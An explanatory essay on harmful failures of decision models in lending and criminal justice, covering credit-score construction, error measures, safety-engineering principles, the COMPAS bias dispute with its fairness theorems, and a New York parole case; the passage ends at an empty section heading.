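# AI failures in parole, credit and image recognition, and the case for safety engineering

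## How a decision model works and what safety engineering means

Banks, courts, hospitals and police forces use computer models to estimate things about people, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release, or whose face is in a camera image. Some of these models have failed in harmful ways. Prisoners have lost the chance of parole because of a model's score, lenders have judged some groups of borrowers less accurately than others, a photo app has labelled Black people as gorillas, and police have pursued the wrong person because of a false face match. Researchers often cite such failures when they argue that AI needs the methods engineers use to keep aircraft and chemical plants safe.

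The models are now in common use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60 percent of the US population lived in jurisdictions where judges consulted a risk assessment tool.

### One loan application

Many of these systems share a basic design, which is easiest to see in lending because lenders have scored borrowers since the late 1950s. Suppose a woman named Ines asks a bank to lend her $6,000 to replace her car. The bank's procedure in this example is standard.

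Somebody built the bank's model well before she applied. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the builder starts with a sample of old accounts, recording what the lender knew about each borrower at the outset and what happened afterwards. Lenders call the accounts that went well "goods" and the others "bads". Most accounts are goods, so it is harder to find enough bads. The traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them.

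The builder has to define "bad" exactly. The scores that American lenders buy from credit bureaus predict whether a person will fall 90 days or more behind on any debt in the next 24 months, as John Ulzheimer explains in VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017). That recorded outcome is the target variable. Nobody tuned these scores to predict bankruptcy or whether a borrower can afford a particular loan. If Ines's bank uses the score to judge whether she can comfortably afford this loan, it is relying on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the bank wants to know.

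Next, the builder sets the weights. The builder turns the records into a small set of characteristics, typically eight to fifteen, and splits each into ranges. One characteristic might be the share of her card limit that a borrower has used, with ranges of under 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, and above 90 percent. Each range is worth a number of points, set by a statistical method called logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of characteristics that best fits the logarithm of the odds of default in the old accounts. The builder then tests the model on a "hold-out" sample of accounts not used in the fitting, and usually drops characteristics that do not help there. When Ines applies, software looks up her points and adds them.

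People can also write the weights by hand. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give the body mass index as an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The index divides weight by the square of height, and a doctor could treat everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. The formula does not come from fitting records of who developed diabetes, and it tends to run too high for tall people. Either way the result is a risk score, a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of an outcome. (Credit scores run backwards, with high numbers for safe borrowers. Below, a high score means a high chance of default.)

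To turn a credit score into a decision, a lender picks a threshold, the score at which it treats a person differently. Each lender sets its own threshold to suit its business. The choice matters because even a very poor score does not determine whether an account will go bad. In figures that the Federal Reserve took from the scoring company Fair Isaac, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people with scores below 520, on a scale from 300 to 850, while about 60 percent did not.

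The last step is the decision. A loan officer may read Ines's score alongside her payslips and overrule it, or software may approve or refuse her without human review. The online lending company Upstart reported in 2026 that more than 90 percent of its loans were fully automated. In court, the judge normally makes the final decision.

### Counting the errors

Take 100 borrowers whose later behaviour the bank knows, and apply the threshold to them after the fact. The numbers here are made up.

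| | Flagged as likely to default | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Repaid | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, is 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged, here 16 of the 80 who repaid, or 20 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model missed, here 8 of the 20 who defaulted, or 40 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turned out to have the outcome, here 12 of 28, or 43 percent.

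These measures differ mainly in what they divide by, so the bank and a critic can both cite accurate figures and still disagree about the model. The bank passes 80 percent of good borrowers, but most of the people it flags would have repaid.

Calibration concerns the score more than the threshold. A score is calibrated if a given value means the same probability of the outcome in every group. For example, among people who score 0.3, about 30 percent of the women and about 30 percent of the men default.

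Accuracy is the measure people use first, and it can be very misleading. The model in the table is right about 76 people out of 100, while a rule that predicts repayment for everyone, without looking at any records, is right about 80. *Classification* gives a more extreme example. A model that predicts no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the next year would be right almost every time but useless for assessing the risk.

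### What the model optimises

When an algorithm fits a model to data, it usually follows a principle that statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Write $x$ for the recorded facts about a person, $y$ for what happened (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and $h$ for the model, so that $h(x)$ is the prediction. A loss function $L(h(x), y)$ measures the size of the error. One common choice is the squared difference: a prediction of 0.3 costs 0.09 if the borrower repays and 0.49 if she defaults. Over $m$ past cases the average loss is

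$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

and the algorithm searches for the $h$ that makes this number as small as it can. The average is the model's objective, the quantity the builder has chosen to optimise. If the past cases are random draws from the same population as the future ones, then with enough of them the average settles close to the loss to expect on new people.

This objective works very well for many purposes, but it omits several things that matter to Ines. It is therefore incompletely specified, meaning that it leaves out something that the people responsible for the system, or those affected by it, care about.

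One omission is whom a mistake harms, and how badly. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) observes that $L$ is normally an abstract distance between prediction and outcome and does not measure harm to people. Kush Varshney, of IBM Research, had already used loans in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) to show that the harm depends on whose interests are counted. The applicant wants approval whatever her record, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants the system not to discriminate. The usual loss function matches the lender's view.

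Some arithmetic on the table shows how much this can change. Say that turning away a good customer costs the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4. The model then costs the bank 16 × 1 + 8 × 4 = 48, while lending to everybody costs 20 × 4 = 80, so the less accurate rule is the better one for the bank. Now add the harm to the people wrongly refused, at 4 units each, because some of them needed the car to get to work. The total for the model rises to 112 and lending to everybody wins. (Default hurts borrowers too, which would shift the sum again.)

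The threshold moves with the costs. If $p$ is the chance of default, refusing is the cheaper choice when $p \times C_{default}$ exceeds $(1-p) \times C_{refusal}$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C_{refusal}}{C_{refusal} + C_{default}}$$

The threshold is 1/5 with the bank's own costs and 5/9 when the refused applicants' costs are included. A builder can use the second set of costs, but someone has to decide to do so and find the numbers. Researchers do not always help with this. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) reviews papers from three machine learning conferences and finds a consistent preference for measures that fit common uses poorly.

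The loss can also depend on who the person is, in which case $L$ needs $x$ as an input. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to score rural applicants in India for solar panel loans. Adding the applicant's surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the model less fair, because surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Dropping the surname did not guarantee fairness, since other facts on the form may correlate with it. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that does not mention a protected group still affects that group unequally.

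The average also covers only the people in the data. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its repayment records cover only the applicants it accepted. In 2012 the online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications and issued 53,367 loans, according to figures in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026). No one knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a lender that tests its model only on accepted borrowers will overestimate how well the model works on all applicants.

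More data of the same kind does not fix this, as an extreme example adapted from Mansouri shows. A bank receives applications from 200 people with identical records and accepts 50, of whom 25 repay and 25 default. A model that predicts repayment for everyone and a model that predicts default for everyone are each wrong about half of these 50. If the 150 refused applicants would all have repaid, the first model is wrong about 25 of the 200 people and the second about 175. If they would all have defaulted, the figures swap. Real applicants are never so uniform, but the bank cannot tell from its files alone how far they are from either extreme.

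Data can also come from the wrong place. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Against Predictive Optimization* that in some places using the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A threshold that made sense for the original data then leads courts to detain too many people.

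Finally, the formula compares a prediction with an outcome but leaves out the effects of acting on the prediction. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the standard setup assumes such action cannot change the outcome. In lending, it easily can. If the bank charges Ines more interest because of her score, her payments go up and she may become more likely to default. A good prediction may also do no good if nobody has a useful response to it. Liu and colleagues compare two American efforts to help students at risk of dropping out. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for schools found weak effects or none. Measuring accuracy on past records would not have revealed this difference, because the benefit depends on how advisers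 and teachers respond to the predictions.

### What engineers mean by safety

Engineers had to deal with missing knowledge long before machine learning. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, money that could save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks the engineer should still include lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. The owners of the *Titanic* believed their ship was unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for about half the people on board.

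The example depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In decision theory, a person faces risk when she knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty when she does not know them well enough. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. Ines's bank faces risk with the sort of people it usually accepts, because it has a fair idea of their default rate, but it has very little idea of the rate among those it has always refused.

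Varshney brought this distinction to machine learning, and later in 2016 he developed it with Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer at the University of Virginia. Following Hansson and Niklas Möller, they defined safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk here means expected severity, the severity of each outcome multiplied by its probability. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. By this definition, empirical risk minimisation achieves safety only in part, at best, because it lowers an expected loss that may not correspond to human harm and does not reduce epistemic uncertainty.

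Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can capture all uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this view but keep the distinction. The practical difference seems small in these cases, since an honest bank would have to assign very wide ranges of probability to the behaviour of people it had never lent to.

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four strategies. Inherently safe design removes a danger instead of controlling it, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. Safety reserves add strength beyond the expected need, so that a bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load expected. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when part of it fails. The classic example is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if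 the driver falls asleep. The closest equivalent in a model is the reject option, a rule under which the model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as warning signs, operator training and regular audits.

Engineers also tend to consider the whole system, not just the component. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, uses an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas makes even a thin-walled tank safer. Similarly, a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can do as much damage as before. Engineers therefore look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm under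 some conditions. For Ines's bank, one hazard would be that software refuses applicants because of errors in their credit files and nobody reviews the refusals. Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before and during use, for such states and the ways they can arise.

The two 2016 papers apply safety engineering to decisions about loans and parole, where errors don't cause physical accidents. Varshney listed medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing as applications in which safety is paramount, because errors can change a person's life and the data are often thin. Varshney and Alemzadeh added prison parole. They left out most of what they called data products, such as advertising, recommendations and spam filters, reasoning that any harm there is delayed and hypothetical. Image labelling doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a racist label does immediate harm but doesn't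 deprive anyone of a loan or their liberty.

There is a harsher view of the whole enterprise. Wang and colleagues compiled 47 systems that predict people's futures in order to make decisions about them, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, lending and health care. They found the same flaws recurring and argue that design or engineering changes cannot easily fix them, so that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. Safety engineers start from the opposite presumption, that people can build a tolerably safe system out of unreliable parts. Which presumption is the better one depends on how particular systems went wrong, and four questions help to find that out:

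1. What did the system predict? For Ines it was a 90-day delay on any debt within two years, whatever the bank's staff believed they were measuring.
2. Which errors did its builders and users count as costly? The bank counted defaults and lost customers. Ines's journey to work did not enter into it.
3. Whom did the data cover? They covered people the bank had already accepted.
4. What did people use the score for? Lenders use credit scores to choose whom to send offers to, to refuse applicants and to set interest rates, and an error that hardly matters in a mailing list can be serious in a refusal.

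## COMPAS in Broward County and the dispute over its errors

In 2008 the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had crowded jails and did not want to build another. It began to score nearly everyone it booked, to help judges identify defendants who posed little enough risk to be released before trial. The scores came from Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) software and cost the county about $22,000 a year. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), working for the American nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, argued in *Machine Bias* that the software was biased against Black people, and they published their data. Most of their figures were right, and so were most of those Northpointe gave in reply.

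### From questionnaire to score

Tim Brennan, a statistician, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan wanted a tool that addressed the major theories of why people commit crimes, so the COMPAS questionnaire is long, with 137 items. Some answers come from criminal records, and defendants give the rest, including whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal". None of the items is about race.

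Most of the items have nothing to do with the risk scores. COMPAS also assesses what help a person may need, such as drug treatment, and equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at only six. (Northpointe now trades as equivant.) An input can itself be a subscale, which combines the answers to several questions. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula for violent reoffending from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. In ordinary notation it is

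$$\text{score} = -w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{education and work} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

where the last three terms are subscales and the weights $w$ are a trade secret. The score for reoffending of any kind has the same form, with subscales for criminal involvement and substance abuse in place of violence and noncompliance. The software compares the raw result with those of a local population and reports a whole number from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

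The guide defines the target variable as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. In practice that means a new arrest, since no one has a record of crimes that police never connect to a person.

### What ProPublica counted

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes ProPublica's method. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. It kept the 11,757 people with a score from before trial and discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, so its results do not bear directly on parole. It then searched the county's court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. It checked 400 of the matches and found that 3.75 percent were wrong.

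ProPublica's error tables cover 7,214 people, followed for two years. Arrests for new criminal offences counted as reoffending, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
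|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. The separate score for violent crime showed a similar gap and was far less reliable. Only 20 percent of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

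Larson and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later arrested again. In that analysis, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company's central argument is about how often the higher-risk label was wrong. Among people who received that label, 37 percent of the Black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the label was wrong slightly more often about white people. COMPAS comes close to what statisticians call predictive parity, which means that the positive predictive value is the same in every group.

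Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by combining medium and high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that the disparity grows if only high scores count. The false positive rates then fall to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a ratio of three to one.

Another, weaker part of ProPublica's answer relies on likelihood ratios. A flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a flagged white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant. But in its own table, 59 percent of flagged white defendants were arrested again, compared with 63 percent of flagged Black defendants. A flag raises the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

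The sharpest criticism came from outside the company, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016). Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for detecting bias in tests. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score means different things in different groups, and a difference in average scores does not by itself prove bias. They reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants and found that the scores meant much the same for both races. Among defendants with low scores, 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for high scores. They also computed the chance that a random defendant who was arrested again had a higher score than a random defendant who was not. It was 0.69 for white defendants and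 0.70 for Black defendants, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the software on the wrong people. Northpointe developed the general and violent scales for people under supervision after conviction, and COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial risks such as failing to appear in court. This is a fair point about the software, but it doesn't justify the county's use of it. Broward gave judges the general and violent scores at pretrial hearings, and ProPublica tested that use.

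Like the bank and its critic, the two sides were dividing by different totals. The false positive rate matters to defendants who will stay out of trouble, because it is the share of such people who get the label anyway. A judge who sees the label has reason to care how often it proves right. Neither measure is safe to rely on alone. If police had booked 1,000 more Black people for minor offences, and all of them had scored low and had no new arrest, the Black false positive rate would have dropped from 44.9 to 28.8 percent without helping anyone who had the label. And a score that gave every Black defendant a 51 percent risk and every white defendant a 39 percent risk, ignoring everything else about them, would be perfectly calibrated but indefensible.

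### Why the error rates had to differ

A short calculation connects the two sides' figures. Take a group of $N$ defendants with base rate $p$, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. Of the $Np$ people with a new arrest, the software flags a share $1-FNR$, which makes $Np(1-FNR)$ correct flags. Of the $N(1-p)$ others it flags a share $FPR$, which makes $N(1-p)FPR$ false flags. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false flags to correct flags is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Therefore

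$$N(1-p)\,FPR = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\,Np\,(1-FNR)$$

and dividing both sides by $N(1-p)$ gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

For Black defendants the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.449. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, and their product is 0.235. Both products match the table because the formula follows from the definitions and does not depend on how the software works.

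Most of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates, as two calculations with the formula show. If white defendants kept their own base rate but had the Black group's PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27.5 percent, still far below the Black group's 44.9 percent. If Black defendants kept their own base rate but had the white group's PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would be 38.3 percent.

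Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that if two groups have different base rates and a test has the same PPV in both, it cannot have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a test that never makes a false flag. The result holds at any threshold where the PPVs are equal, so Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance by moving the line between low and medium.

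Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would make the software miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28 percent. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. But then two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

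Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match the actual rates in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
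- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. The reason is close to the one above. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, which rearranges to

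$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If $y$ is the same in both groups but $p$ differs, then $x$ must also differ, unless $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. For instance, if $y$ is 0.6, innocent people get an average score of 0.42 when the base rate is 51 percent and 0.26 when it is 39 percent.

The theorem covers any way of turning facts about people into probabilities, whether a computer or a judge does it. It applies even to someone who knows the true probability for every combination of recorded facts. Asking for approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

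*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) later described a combination that neither theorem rules out. It requires calibration from the score but equal error rates only from the yes-or-no decision that a threshold produces. Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and a classifier has false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent in each. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 35 have the outcome. In the second it flags 46, of whom 28 do. If flagged people are scored at 70 percent in the first group and 61 percent in the second, and the others at 30 and 22 percent, every score is accurate, and a threshold of 50 percent for both groups reproduces the equal error rates.

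This doesn't contradict Chouldechova, because the PPVs differ (70 and 61 percent). It is possible only if, in each group, the average risk of flagged people is at or above the threshold and the average risk of the others is below it, which may require better data than the builder has. Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removes the disparity in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. But it classifies some people differently than the most accurate prediction would.

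So a builder can choose which kind of equality to give up, but mathematics alone can't settle the choice, which depends partly on how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone wrongly. By the threshold formula used for Ines's loan, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging anyone with more than a 28 percent chance of a new arrest, and a ratio of 15 means flagging anyone above about 6 percent. Even people with low COMPAS scores are well above 6 percent on average, so under the higher estimate the county would flag practically everybody. The legal scholar Eaglin argues that the developers of such tools make such choices, about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, with no law to guide them.

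### A mistake in the data

These calculations all use ProPublica's counts, which contain an error that both sides missed for three years. ProPublica stopped collecting records on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This added 998 people to the data, all with a new arrest.

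Without these 998 people, the sample shrinks to 6,216 and the share with a new arrest within two years falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It falls from 51 to 43 percent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change, because the 998 had much the same scores as other people with new arrests.

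The correction weakens Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's. The PPV drops to 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants, so a higher-risk label on a white defendant was wrong slightly more often than it was right. The argument from base rates still holds. With the corrected counts, white defendants would have a false positive rate of about 26 percent if they had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants.

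### Does race affect the score?

The theorems explain the gap in error rates, but not the result of ProPublica's regression, which compared people with similar records. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her two co-authors disputed that result. They argued that ProPublica had misjudged the effect of age.

The lead example in *Machine Bias* compares two people who differ in age as well as race. Police arrested an 18-year-old Black woman and a 41-year-old white man over thefts of about $80 each. She had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record and he had served five years for armed robbery, yet COMPAS rated her high risk and him low. Two years later she had no new charges and he was back in prison. COMPAS gives young people much higher scores, and in the Broward data the median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

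To isolate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. People with these scores should have no points from anything else, so by Northpointe's printed formula their scores should fall on a straight line. Instead, the line bent, with the raw score falling by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict what remained. Adding race barely improved the predictions, reducing the best model's typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

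They overstated one part of their case when they faulted ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age. The regression that Larson and colleagues published sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The objection is still partly right, because a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same band and COMPAS treats them very differently. It applies better to a regression by Chouldechova, who did assume a straight-line effect and found that, among people without a new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

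The reconstruction is also uncertain. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about education, work and substance abuse, those most likely to serve as proxies for race. In the original paper they also found little effect of criminal history on the scores, which would be odd for a tool of this kind. Northpointe replied that the software counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had used charges, and that the formula in its guide was only an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reran the analysis with arrests and got a somewhat clearer pattern. They rejected the claim that the formula was informal, pointing out that it is an equation.

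Their main complaint was about secrecy, and the episode supports them. Researchers spent years trying to infer from scatter plots what the company could have settled by publishing a page of weights. The critics also showed that even a very simple model can produce a racial gap. A rule that predicts a new arrest only for people aged 24 or under has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, roughly half the gap for COMPAS. Because everyone can see how this rule works, people can debate whether it is fair to use age.

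### Lay people and simple rules

In *Science Advances* in January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with the guesses of lay people and with a rule that used only two facts about each defendant. They reported that all three were about equally accurate. Zoukis, in *Risk Assessment Software*, a news report on the study, took this as evidence that the software predicts no better than people do. The company equivant saw the same "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as favorable to COMPAS, because pooling many people's guesses is known to work well. It also suspected that the researchers had tested the two-fact rule on the data they had used to build it, which would make the rule look more accurate than it is.

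In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS was right about 65.8 percent of defendants when a score of 5 was used as the cutoff for predicting a new arrest. Predicting that nobody would have a new arrest would have been right about 63.8 percent. For white defendants, that prediction would have been right more often than COMPAS, 69.8 percent of the time against 68.9. The scores do carry information, since people with high scores had new arrests far more often than people with low ones. But a county that pays for software using 137 answers per defendant might reasonably expect better predictions than it could get from age and a count of past arrests.

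### Arrests and crimes

Everyone in the dispute measured reoffending by new arrests. A judge deciding on release cares about new crimes, and arrests are a loose proxy for them. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed a crime without getting caught. Arrests can also overstate reoffending, because not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the offences that counted included driving with an expired licence. Rudin and colleagues agreed that convictions would be a better measure but did not have complete records of them.

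These errors matter more because they differ between groups. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are 40 and 30 percent, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous, and the usual tests for bias will not detect this because they rely on the same arrest records.

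No one knows whether anything like this happened in Broward County. Policing alone could have produced the corrected base rates of 43 and 30 percent only if police caught Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones. The data cannot show whether they did, because they include only the people who were caught. Flores and colleagues wrote that the difference in base rates reflects both defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system, and they allowed that the system itself might be biased against poor minorities. They hoped that risk scores would reduce such bias. But if the bias is in the arrests, a score that predicts arrests accurately will carry it into the next decision.

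The dispute established that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were roughly equally likely to be arrested again, and that this parity also led COMPAS to flag many more Black defendants who had no new arrest. The two findings are compatible, so ProPublica was wrong to treat the gap in error rates as sufficient proof of a biased formula, and Northpointe was wrong to treat predictive parity as an answer to the people the label harmed.

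It is harder to say how much the wrong labels harmed defendants, because a label does harm only if a judge acts on it, and the error tables count only the labels. Broward's judges were free to ignore the scores, and the judge who handled most of the pretrial hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Angwin and colleagues found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but noted that they may also have been poorer and less able to pay for bail. Barenstein mentions an analysis by the economist Bo Cowgill, who compared defendants whose scores fell just above or below the line between two labels and found that the label had some effect.

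## Risk scores in parole decisions in New York and Louisiana

Parole is release before the end of a sentence, under supervision. In most American states a board decides who gets parole. When the board explains a refusal, the effect of a risk score is easier to see than in Broward County. A New York board cited a COMPAS score when it refused a prisoner parole in 2016. Louisiana went further in 2024 and barred parole for anyone whose score is above the lowest band.

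### An error in question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him over the armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. A court convicted him of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later he was in Eastern Correctional Facility in New York State, with no disciplinary infraction in the past decade and a job waiting for him. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole. One of its main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

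Rodríguez wrote to Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, who told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). New York's version of COMPAS had two inputs about misconduct. One was the official disciplinary record, and the other was question 19, which asked the prison employee filling in the form whether the person seemed to have notable disciplinary issues. The employee ticked "yes" for Rodríguez.

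Rodríguez wanted to know whether that answer mattered, so he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score dropped from 8 to 1 on the ten-point scale after the prison reassessed him and changed his answer to that question from "yes" to "no". Rodríguez also found men who had been violent within the past two years but had low misconduct scores, because their evaluators had ticked "no".

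This was good detective work, but he still could not work out what his own score should have been, because the weights were secret and the same change might move one man's score by seven points and another's by fewer. In the magazine, Wexler wrote that he had shown the error was significant, but in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) she wrote that without the weights he could not explain its effect or persuade anyone to correct it. Both accounts can be true if he knew that the answer mattered but could not calculate how much.

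In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed with him, writing that the answer should be changed and that the old assessment should not go to his next hearing. Nobody made a new one, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score and argued that it did not describe him. The board granted parole, and he left prison in mid-May, ten months after the refusal.

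The board granted him parole at the second hearing with the same score, so the COMPAS score did not make the first refusal inevitable. But it gave the board a reason to refuse that a correctly completed form would probably have removed. Wexler thinks the prisoner might have been released much earlier, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

There were problems besides secrecy. The prison could have rerun the software with one answer changed, as it had for the other man, without requiring Northpointe to disclose anything. New York had no working procedure to make someone do this before the hearing. Question 19 was also a poor input, because it let an employee's opinion override a written record that anyone could check. And the board wanted to know how Rodríguez would behave outside, for which a score about misconduct in prison is at best a proxy.

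### The Wisconsin ruling on secret scores

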